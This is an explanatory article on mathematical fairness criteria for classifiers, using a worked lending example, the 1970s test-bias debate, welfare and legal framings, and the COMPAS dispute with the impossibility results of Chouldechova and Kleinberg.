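# The values built into mathematical fairness criteria for classification, compared with welfare economics and discrimination law

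## What do the main fairness criteria require of a classifier?

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use statistical predictions to make many decisions, such as predictions of whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. A classifier is the rule that turns such data into a decision by sorting people into two classes, such as approve and refuse. A classifier can work well for one group of people and badly for another, so statisticians and computer scientists have defined formal fairness criteria, which are conditions under which it treats groups alike. Most of these criteria require some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be the same in every group. A classifier that equalises one of the many possible rates usually leaves others unequal.

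Algorithmic fairness became a prominent subject in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict reoffending, was unfair to Black defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that dispute set off much of the current literature. The criteria are much older. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to researchers who studied school and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973. Linn formulated predictive parity the same year, without recommending it, and Petersen and Novick formulated equalised odds in 1976. The work then mostly stopped, because the field had several competing definitions and no agreed way to choose between them.

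### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The lender is the decision-maker, and the applicants are the decision subjects. The lender wants to predict the label, the recorded outcome, which here is repayment. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses lending as one of its two running cases and writes Y = 1 for a person who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default. It writes D = 1 when the lender grants the loan and D = 0 when it refuses, so a decision is correct when D equals Y. "Positive" therefore means "would repay", and classing someone as positive means approving them. G can stand for the applicant's group.

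From each application the lender computes a score S, its estimate of the probability that the person will repay. For simplicity, suppose the score is always either 0.8 or 0.2. In A, 700 people score 0.8 and 300 score 0.2. In B, 300 score 0.8 and 700 score 0.2. Suppose too that the estimates exactly match the repayment rates in each group, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, and 20% of those who score 0.2. Then 560 + 60 = 620 people in A would repay, and 240 + 140 = 380 in B. The share of a group that has the outcome is its base rate, which is 62% for A and 38% for B.

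The lender turns scores into decisions with a threshold, a cut-off at or above which it approves. Where it puts the cut-off depends on its utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person or institution. If a repaid loan earns the lender g, a default costs it c and a refusal is worth nothing either way, then approving someone with score s brings in s × g − (1 − s) × c on average. That is above zero when s is greater than c / (g + c). With a default twice as costly as a repaid loan is profitable, the cut-off is two thirds, and the lender approves everyone at 0.8 and nobody at 0.2. It would do the same for any cost between a quarter of the gain and four times the gain. (It can get stricter than that. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, imagine a default that costs six times what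 a good loan earns. The cut-off would then be about 0.86, and this lender would close its doors.)

### The confusion matrix

Each applicant falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the lender approved the loan and whether the applicant would repay it. A true positive (TP) is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive (FP) is an approved applicant who would default. A false negative (FN) is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative (TN) is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. Statisticians call the table of these four groups a confusion matrix.

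| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 560 (TP) | 140 (FP) | 240 (TP) | 60 (FP) |
| Refused | 60 (FN) | 240 (TN) | 140 (FN) | 560 (TN) |

A real lender could not fill in the bottom row, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". The fairness criteria differ in how much of the table they need. The lender can calculate from its own records what share of each group it approved and what share of its borrowers repaid. But any measure that covers everyone who would have repaid, approved or not, requires a guess about the 1,000 applicants it turned away.

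### The criteria that compare groups

Statistical parity holds when the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of approval given that the applicant belongs to A. The lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B, so it fails the test. Since Y is not in the formula, statistical parity puts no limit on whom the lender picks within a group. The lender could satisfy the criterion by approving the 700 high scorers in A and the 700 low scorers in B, although only 140 of those B borrowers would repay. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm selects unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) also points out that when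 base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even perfect prediction. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 620 people in A and 380 in B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that a perfect classifier always meets. Equal opportunity looks only at the people who would repay and requires that they have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

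This probability is the true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN). In A it is 560 / 620, or 90.3%, and in B it is 240 / 380, or 63.2%. The lender therefore turns away about one in ten of the people in A who would have repaid, and more than a third of those in B.

Equalised odds keeps that requirement and adds the matching one for people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

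With y = 0, the probability is the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of people without the outcome whom the lender classes as positive. It is 140 / 380, or 36.8%, in A and 60 / 620, or 9.7%, in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mistakenly divides the false positives by everyone classed as positive, which gives the false discovery rate instead. For this lender the false discovery rate is 20% in both groups, so the mistake would hide the large disparity in false positive rates.

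Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome. It requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), to be equal across groups. In group A, 560 of 700 borrowers repay, and in group B, 240 of 300 do, so the value is 80% in both. This is P(Y = 1 | D = 1), whereas equal opportunity uses P(D = 1 | Y = 1). In group A, both fractions have the same numerator, the 560 people who received loans and repaid them, but predictive parity divides by the 700 who received loans and equal opportunity divides by the 620 who would repay.

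Calibration applies to the score itself. Among people with a score of s, a share s must have the outcome, in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

The lender's scores meet this by construction.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 70% | 30% | Statistical parity | No |
| True positive rate | 90.3% | 63.2% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds | No |
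| False positive rate | 36.8% | 9.7% | Equalised odds | No |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity | Yes |
| Share who would repay at a score of 0.8 | 80% | 80% | Calibration | Yes |
| Share who would repay at a score of 0.2 | 20% | 20% | Calibration | Yes |

Mitchell and colleagues also list equal overall accuracy among the criteria, but it does not settle the choice between the others. The lender meets it, making 800 correct decisions and 200 mistakes in each group, yet the types of mistake differ. In A it makes 140 bad loans and refuses 60 good applicants, and in B it makes 60 bad loans and refuses 140 good applicants. More generally, when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect, no classifier can have both predictive parity and equalised odds, except in degenerate cases.

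All of these rates come from the eight counts in the confusion matrix. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because one can check them without knowing the score's inputs or how it was computed, which makes them practical for an outside auditor. It also means that two lenders with the same eight counts get the same result, even if one is careless about group B and the other has done its best with poor data.

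### More on calibration

The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing to its reader whichever group the applicant belongs to. If 0.8 meant an 80% chance of repayment in group A and a 60% chance in group B, a loan officer would have a reason to treat two applicants who scored 0.8 differently because of their groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives this argument and uses a strict definition, in which the share of applicants who repay must equal the score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires only that the share be the same in both groups. If 60% of applicants who scored 0.8 repaid in each group, the lender would meet the second definition but not the first. The difference matters little in practice, since relabelling 0.8 as 0.6 would fix the error.

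Calibration and predictive parity are closely related. In the lender's case they coincide because the score has only two values, but they can differ when it has more. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the approved applicants in A all scored 0.9 while those in B all scored 0.7. Then 90% of the A borrowers and 70% of the B borrowers would repay, so predictive parity would fail despite the perfect calibration.

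Calibration also differs from the other criteria because it depends only on the score, as Hutchinson and Mitchell observe, while the others depend on where the lender sets the threshold. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.2, it would approve everybody, regardless of its predictions. Approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates would all be 100% in both groups, so statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds would hold. Predictive parity would fail, at 62% against 38%. Every result in the table would change except those for calibration.

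Scores can also be compared without a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues require the average score of people who have the outcome to be equal across groups, and likewise the average score of people who do not. The lender fails both conditions. People who would repay have an average score of 0.74 in A and 0.58 in B, and people who would default have an average score of 0.42 in A and 0.26 in B.

Calibration within groups is often the easiest criterion to meet, because ordinary machine learning tends to produce it by default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, with no step to make it fair, and found its scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. This result depends on group membership being predictable from the data, either directly or through other variables. When it is, requiring calibration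 may change very little about what an institution already does.

### Individual fairness

None of these criteria protects any particular person, because they constrain only group averages. Dwork and colleagues instead proposed a condition on pairs of people, that similar people should get similar treatment. They assume a metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between two people for the task, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to 1 for people who are entirely unlike. The classifier may use chance, and two people's probabilities of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them. For the lender, suppose the distance is the difference in score, so that an applicant at 0.8 and one at 0.2 are 0.6 apart. The lender always approves the first and always refuses the second, a gap of 1, so it breaks the condition even though it never looks at anyone's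 group. Approving all the high scorers and a random 40% of the low scorers would satisfy it. What the condition requires depends on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is among the hardest parts of the scheme. They wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

### Who gains from a false positive?

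Calling repayment the "positive" outcome is a convention, and the meaning of "positive" varies between papers. Hardt and colleagues use it for the outcome that counts in a person's favour, such as repaying a loan. In Chouldechova's paper on predicting reoffending, a positive is a defendant the tool rates as high-risk. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that the same confusion arises within lending, where some analysts treat default as the positive class, which swaps false positives with false negatives.

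The choice changes who has a complaint. Suppose the same counts described 2,000 defendants, the score were the probability of rearrest, and a judge detained everyone with a score of 0.8. The false positive rates would still be 36.8% in A and 9.7% in B, but they would now be the shares of people detained among those who would not have been rearrested. A's higher rate, which in the loan example meant that more of its would-be defaulters got the loans they had asked for, would now be its strongest grievance.

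A false positive rate measures how often a classifier makes a certain kind of mistake, but the harm depends on what happens to the people affected. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who cannot repay it. Mitchell and colleagues note that such a loan may damage the borrower's credit record, so the mistake does not always benefit the borrower. A high-risk rating is not always a penalty, either. Chouldechova mentions a US federal tool meant to direct help to the people most likely to reoffend.

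### Terms from economics and law

Welfare economics deals with that question by assigning utilities to the applicants as well as the lender. A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes. The utilitarian version adds them up, and other versions give extra weight to the worst off. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, contrast this with a popular approach in the literature on algorithms, where a criterion such as equalised odds is a fixed constraint and the classifier is made as accurate as that constraint allows.

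US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Computer scientists sometimes use "disparate impact" more loosely. Chouldechova, for example, applies it to any penalty policy with an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry likens disparate impact to a comparison of selection rates, which is the comparison statistical parity makes. The likeness is only partial, because statistical parity makes no exception for justified differences. The lender's approval rates of 70% and 30% violate it whatever the lender's reason for them.

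## What values does each criterion take for granted?

The lender's same 2,000 decisions fail statistical parity but pass predictive parity. Which result matters depends on who has a claim to a loan and whether the repayment records represent the applicants fairly. More data of the same kind would not settle either question. Researchers studying school and employment tests faced this problem in the 1970s, and their debate already included most of the positions people take today.

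### The 1970s debate on fair tests

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the US company Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. She proposed that a test was biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of one group. The lender's scores would pass, since they match the repayment rates in both groups. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that accurate prediction was not enough when base rates differ. He wanted the number of people accepted, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group. In A, the lender approves 700 people when 620 would repay, a ratio of 1.13. In B, it approves 300 when 380 would repay, a ratio of 0.79. Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no modern fairness criterion that matches Thorndike's ratio, though B's applicants might well complain that theirs is lower.

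Cole's equal-opportunity rule came out of the same argument. She presented it in *Bias in Selection*, a research report from the US college-testing organisation ACT, and acknowledged that each definition of bias rests on different values. Richard Darlington proposed that an institution express its values as a number, by deciding how many points of predicted performance it was willing to give up to admit a member of a minority group. It would then pick the applicants with the best adjusted predictions.

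In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the competing definitions to three incompatible ethical positions. Under what they called unqualified individualism, an institution should choose the people with the best predicted performance and use any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. Qualified individualism has the same aim but bars race and sex as predictors, however informative they are. Supporters of quotas believe each group has a right to a share of the places. Suppose knowing an applicant's group would improve the lender's forecasts. Even if they agreed on every fact about repayment, an unqualified individualist would think it unfair to applicants to ignore their group, and a qualified individualist would think it unfair to use it.

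Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su argued in 1975 that an institution should state its values openly and derive its selection rule from them. Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, described the method in detail. For each group, the institution assigns a utility to four outcomes: accepting or rejecting someone who would succeed, and accepting or rejecting someone who would fail. It then sets each group's cut-off to maximise expected utility. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, credited the model to Gross and Su and to her own 1974 work, and solved it both with and without a fixed number of places.

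Su's main argument against the older rules was that an institution following one of them acts as if it had utilities, whether or not it has thought about them. Suppose, as before, that a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, and that the lender approves 400 of B's 700 low scorers to meet statistical parity. Only 20% of them would repay. At that rate, a loan breaks even only if a repayment is worth four times the cost of a default, so the lender is acting as if a repaid loan in B were worth eight times a repaid loan in A. If 40% of B's low scorers would repay, the factor would be three. The implied values change with the data, and Su warned that they can contradict the institution's own goals.

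On her view, people who accept the stated utilities will call the procedure fair and people who reject them will not, so a universally fair procedure cannot exist. Petersen and Novick also arrived at utilities in 1976, by a different route. Equalised odds adds a second equality to Cole's, for people who would fail, and a cut-off that achieves one usually misses the other. Petersen and Novick concluded that parity between groups was not a workable idea and that institutions should maximise expected utility, counting the social value of reducing disadvantage. (They overstated the conflict. As Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, they wrongly believed that both equalities could hold only if base rates were equal.)

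Somebody has to supply the numbers, which is difficult. Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force, counted sixteen utility models for choosing staff since 1939. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, whose 1957 book was the first full treatment of the subject, considered estimating costs the method's critical weakness. A lender can at least consult its accounts, but putting a number on the value of reducing disadvantage is much harder, and Su's method includes no guidance on what that number should be.

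### Equal benefit for equal claims

In Su's model the utilities are those of whoever makes the decision. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, kept the four outcomes but counted what the decision subjects gain and lose. In their framework, choosing a fairness criterion means choosing how good each outcome is for the applicant, which groups to compare, which people have equal moral claims to the benefit, and what pattern a just distribution follows. The standard criteria all use the pattern of equality. Among people with equal claims, average utility must be the same in each group:

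E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

U is the applicant's utility. J is the fact that separates people with different claims, which Baumann and colleagues call the claim differentiator. (They also allow other patterns, such as doing the best for the worst-off group, which have counterparts among the social welfare functions of economics.)

Write w11 for the utility of getting a loan and repaying it, and w10 for getting one and defaulting. For applicants whom the lender refuses, write w01 if they would have repaid and w00 if they would have defaulted. Equal opportunity follows if J is the label and only people who would repay count. Their average utility in a group is

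w01 + (w11 − w01) × true positive rate

If w11 and w01 differ, and each is the same in both groups, the groups have equal average utility exactly when they have equal true positive rates. The other criteria follow in the same way from different choices.

| Criterion | People with equal claims | Condition on the applicant's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All applicants | w11 = w10 and w01 = w00, and approval differs in value from refusal |
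| Equal opportunity | People who would repay | w11 ≠ w01 |
| Equalised odds | People who would repay and, separately, people who would default | w11 ≠ w01 and w10 ≠ w00 |
| Predictive parity | Approved applicants | w11 ≠ w10 |
| Calibration | People with the same score | 1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting |

In every row, the relevant utilities must also be the same for both groups. Strict calibration further requires the average utility among people with a score of s to equal s.

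Statistical parity suits the complaint that a group is missing out on loans. It treats all applicants as having an equal claim and ignores the label, which appeals to people who distrust the records. But it assumes that w11 = w10, meaning that a loan benefits an applicant equally whether or not they can repay it. Baumann and colleagues give a medical case in which the equivalent assumption is false. Over the following year, cancer patients who take a new drug without side effects lose nothing, untreated patients lose the equivalent of 0.4 of a year of full health, and treated patients who suffer side effects lose 0.8. Under statistical parity, everyone who gets the drug counts as having benefited, including the patients whom it leaves worse off than no treatment would.

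Equal opportunity assumes that only applicants who would have repaid can have a grievance when the lender turns them away. It does not count what happens to defaulters. Basing claims on future repayment is open to dispute, because an applicant whose parents can cover a missed instalment is more likely to repay than an equally careful applicant without that help. If group A is richer, equal opportunity gives it a stronger claim to credit partly because of its wealth.

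Equal opportunity also depends on a loan mattering equally to both groups. If a loan to a good borrower is worth 1 and a refusal is worth 0, good borrowers average 0.90 in A and 0.63 in B. Suppose a loan makes 1.5 times as much difference to people in B because they have fewer other lenders to turn to. If a loan is worth 1.5 to them and a refusal is still worth 0, B's average rises to 0.95, above A's. If a loan is still worth 1 and a refusal is worth −0.5, B's average falls to 0.45. The difference between approval and refusal is 1.5 in both cases, but which group appears worse off depends on where zero is set. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are difficult to define in practice, and the choice of zero is one reason.

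Equalised odds also compares people who would default, but only with each other. The lender approves a much larger share of them in A than in B. If even a bad loan helps the borrower, B's defaulters have the grievance, because they seldom get a loan. If a bad loan ruins the borrower, the grievance belongs to A's defaulters, who get more of them. Equalised odds requires the same correction in either case, because its condition is only that w10 and w00 differ, in either direction. It also doesn't weigh the two kinds of grievance against each other, so equally large gaps among defaulters and among repayers count as equally serious violations.

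Predictive parity, also known as the outcome test, is harder to read as a theory of what applicants deserve. The claim differentiator is the decision itself, so approved applicants have equal claims because the lender approved them, and refused applicants are left out of the comparison. The criterion better fits a lender's objection that its loans to one group fail more often, or applicants' suspicion that the lender held their group to a stricter standard. An unusually high repayment rate among that group's borrowers would be some evidence for the suspicion. In 1971, Einhorn and Bass proposed a version that compares only the people at each group's cut-off, where a difference in standards would show most directly.

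Calibration is about accurate information. Under this criterion, people can complain if their scores understate their chances because of their group, and so can loan officers whom the scores mislead. Two people with the same score have the same claim regardless of what produced their scores, even if it was a history that left one group poorer.

| Criterion | Complaint it addresses | What it takes as given | Basis of a claim to a loan | Gains and losses it measures |
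|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Members of one group get fewer loans | The groups, and that a loan is equally good for everyone | Being an applicant | Approvals across the whole group, with no account of defaults |
| Equal opportunity | Good borrowers in one group get more refusals | The groups, the label and the base rates | Being someone who would repay | Approvals and refusals of people who would repay |
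| Equalised odds | The same, and unequal treatment of people who would default | The groups, the label and the base rates | Being alike in whether one would repay | Approvals and refusals of each kind of person, kept separate |
| Predictive parity | One group had to meet a higher standard, or its loans fail more often | The groups, the label, the base rates and the lender's choice of borrowers | Having been approved | Repayments and defaults among borrowers only |
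| Calibration | A score means something different for one group | The groups, the label, the base rates and the data behind the score | Having the same score | Errors in the score, with no account of decisions |

All five criteria take the groups as given, and the choice of groups can hide large disparities. For example, a lender with 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men as applicants might approve all the Black men and white women but none of the Black women or white men. Half of each race and half of each sex would get loans, so statistical parity would hold for both race and sex. Baumann and colleagues accept that averages can be manipulated in this way. They suggest comparing groups whose membership plausibly causes an unjust inequality, and narrowing the groups where necessary, but add that moral judgements become harder as the number of groups grows.

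### The label as a value choice

Four of the five criteria compare decisions or scores with a label that somebody chose. Even "repayment" depends on someone deciding how many late instalments count as a default and over what period. Different choices could change the base rates of A and B by different amounts.

The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems widely used to pick patients for programmes of extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported on in 2019. The programmes were for people with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Unequal access to care meant that less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked out for extra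 help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls using cost as a stand-in for need a flawed design choice.

Checking calibration against the algorithm's own label, cost, would not have revealed the problem, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. The disparity appeared when the researchers compared the scores with measures of illness. Cost is a reasonable label for an insurer that wants to reduce spending. A patient would rather the algorithm predicted illness, or perhaps how much the extra care would help. Choosing among these labels means choosing whose aims the programme serves, and it comes before any choice of fairness criterion.

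Sometimes the institution knows what it wants to predict but cannot record it. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give sentencing as an example. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data show only who was caught. They cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same offence. If so, some of the difference in recorded reoffending reflects policing, and one cannot tell from the records how much.

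### Two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) states this problem in general terms by distinguishing three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities an ideal decision would be based on, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what an institution can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the outcomes. Since nobody can inspect the construct space, anyone who wants to show that a decision is fair must make assumptions about it. Friedler and colleagues call these assumptions worldviews and describe two.

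In the worldview "what you see is what you get", the data are close to the truth, so people who look alike in the records are alike, within a small error. B's lower repayment rate would then reflect a real difference in the applicants' ability to repay. In the worldview "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the quality that matters, so a large gap in the data must come from how that quality was measured. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. As an example, they cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students.

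"We're all equal" has a second reading. The groups may really differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools, and the institution ought to decide as if they did not. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. But better measurement could count for or against the factual reading, while no measurement could refute the moral one. A lender who adopts the moral reading expects more defaults in B and has to decide who will pay for them.

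The same college could reasonably hold either worldview, depending on what it thinks admission is for. If it wants to reward achievement at the age of 18 and trusts its exams, it can take the results at face value. If it wants to offset differences of class background, it should treat applicants from different classes as equal. Friedler and colleagues draw here on the economist John Roemer, who sees this as a disagreement about how long society should level the playing field and when people become responsible for their own efforts.

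Friedler and colleagues then showed that a safeguard can work under one worldview and fail under the other. If the data are accurate, treating similar people similarly gives fair results, although a yes-or-no decision will always separate some nearly identical people at the cut-off. Giving groups the same spread of outcomes avoids discrimination if the groups are equal. If they are unequal, it discriminates against the more able group, whose members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

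### Which criterion follows from which worldview?

Yeom and Tschantz use the two worldviews to derive particular criteria. They start from a wrong they call disparity amplification, in which the gap between the groups' approval rates is larger than the gap in the quality that truly matters. In their analysis, a worldview supports a criterion if every classifier that meets the criterion avoids amplification and a perfect classifier would meet the criterion.

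They derive statistical parity from the worldview "we're all equal." Under this view the true gap between the groups is zero, so any difference in approval rates amplifies it, and the lender's entire gap of 40 percentage points is excess. If the worldview is mistaken, statistical parity makes the lender's decisions less accurate. For example, if the recorded gap of 24 points (62% against 38%) is real, a lender who meets statistical parity can make the right decision for at most 88% of applicants on average across the two groups, even if it knows exactly who would repay.

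From "what you see is what you get" they derive equalised odds. When both error rates are equal across groups, a little algebra gives

gap in approval rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

The bracket cannot exceed 1, so the gap in approvals is never wider than 24 points. The actual lender breaks equalised odds and has a gap of 40 points, so it amplifies the disparity even if its records are perfect. If the records are biased, meeting equalised odds no longer protects against amplifying the disparity. A lender that predicts the recorded label without error, approving 620 people in A and 380 in B, meets equalised odds. But if the records wrongly class another 240 equally creditworthy people in B as defaulters, the lender turns away almost 39% of B's good borrowers and none of A's.

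Neither worldview yields predictive parity. Yeom and Tschantz use a stricter form of it, which also requires equal repayment rates among refused applicants, and the lender meets that too, at 20% in each group. The algebra now runs the other way:

gap in base rates = (repayment rate if approved − repayment rate if refused) × gap in approval rates

For the lender this is 0.24 = (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40. The gap in approvals must be at least as wide as the gap in base rates, and it can be far wider. The lender could refuse only ten people in A (three high scorers and seven low) and approve only ten in B (seven high scorers and three low). In each group, about 62% of approved applicants and about 38% of refused ones would repay. Predictive parity would therefore hold, to within rounding, even though the lender gave out loans almost entirely by group.

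Calibration does somewhat better. If the records are accurate, the two groups' average calibrated scores differ by exactly as much as their base rates, which here are 0.62 and 0.38. But when the lender applies a threshold to turn scores into decisions, that 24-point difference grows to 40 points.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, had instead paired "what you see is what you get" with calibration. As Yeom and Tschantz report his reasoning, accurate and calibrated scores ensure that no applicant does worse than a less qualified one. The lender meets this standard, since it never refuses anyone who scores higher than a person it approves, but it also widens the gap between the groups. So deriving equalised odds depends on the wrong one wants to prevent as well as on the worldview. Someone who cares about the order in which individuals get loans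 has little reason to accept disparity amplification as the test. (The philosopher Brian Hedden later defended calibration by a separate argument.) Yeom and Tschantz do not claim that their test captures fairness as a whole. A classifier could judge everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other wrongly without amplifying any disparity, and it may be fair to amplify a disparity that benefits a group with a history of oppression.

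They also doubt that either worldview is often true, and propose a range between them. A number α, from 0 to 1, represents the share of the recorded gap that is real, and the gap in approval rates is allowed to be at most α times the recorded gap. This is statistical parity when α is 0 and a weaker requirement than equalised odds when α is 1. If half the difference between A and B is real, the lender's approval rates are allowed to differ by up to 12 points. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high may amplify the disparity. To choose α, the lender would need evidence from outside its own repayment records about how far to trust those records.

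## Why can the criteria not all be met at once?

The lender's decisions meet predictive parity and fail equalised odds. The lender could not have met both, because its two groups have different base rates and its predictions are imperfect. Researchers proved this in 2016, during the dispute over COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, so a "positive" here is a defendant rated higher-risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

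| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher-risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its complaint on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

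Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias and relied on the last row, where a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. The company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. Chouldechova confirmed from the same data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and came close to predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs. She also found that the error rates stayed unequal at the stricter cut-off some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

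ProPublica and Northpointe largely agreed about the numbers. According to Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, ProPublica's measure reflects the principle that people who go on to behave in the same way should be treated the same, and Northpointe's reflects the principle that people who are equally likely to reoffend should be. A judge doesn't know what a defendant will do, so the judge mostly needs the score to be reliable. A defendant who never reoffends has more reason to care how often such people are rated high-risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes a similar point about hiring, where predictive parity tends to matter more to the employer and error rates to the applicants.

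The two kinds of measure are easy to mix up. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica at one point described the 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the tool had misclassified. By its own counts, that share was 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the disparity runs in the opposite direction.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in the COMPAS data follows from arithmetic. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and TPR is the true positive rate.

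- The group has pN people with the outcome, and the classifier correctly picks out a share TPR of them, so TP = TPR × pN.
- True positives make up a share PPV of everyone classed as positive and false positives make up the rest, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome.

Putting these together gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

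For the lender, "positive" again means approved. The identity gives the same false positive rates as the confusion matrix:

Group A: (0.62 / 0.38) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.903 = 0.368

Group B: (0.38 / 0.62) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.632 = 0.097

Under predictive parity the middle term is the same for both groups. If the true positive rates were also the same, only the first term could differ. That term is about 2.7 times as large in A as in B, so A's false positive rate would have to be about 2.7 times B's. Equal base rates would remove the conflict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* points out that a PPV of 100% would too. For example, a lender that approved half of the people who would repay in each group, and nobody else, would meet both predictive parity and equalised odds, but it would have to be certain that every borrower it approved would repay.

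By the same calculation, if COMPAS had had the same PPV and true positive rate for both races, the difference in base rates alone would still have made the false positive rate 63% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, at 91%, mostly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated its base rates of reoffending. Correcting the cut-off date lowers the overall rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the error rates, but it does change the predictive values. The identity implies that a higher-risk rating would have been right about 52% of the time instead of 61%. The mistake therefore weakens Northpointe's evidence, which came from the same data, more than it weakens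 ProPublica's.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that its average among people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and that its average among people without the outcome is also the same in both groups. The theorem applies to the scores themselves, with no threshold involved.

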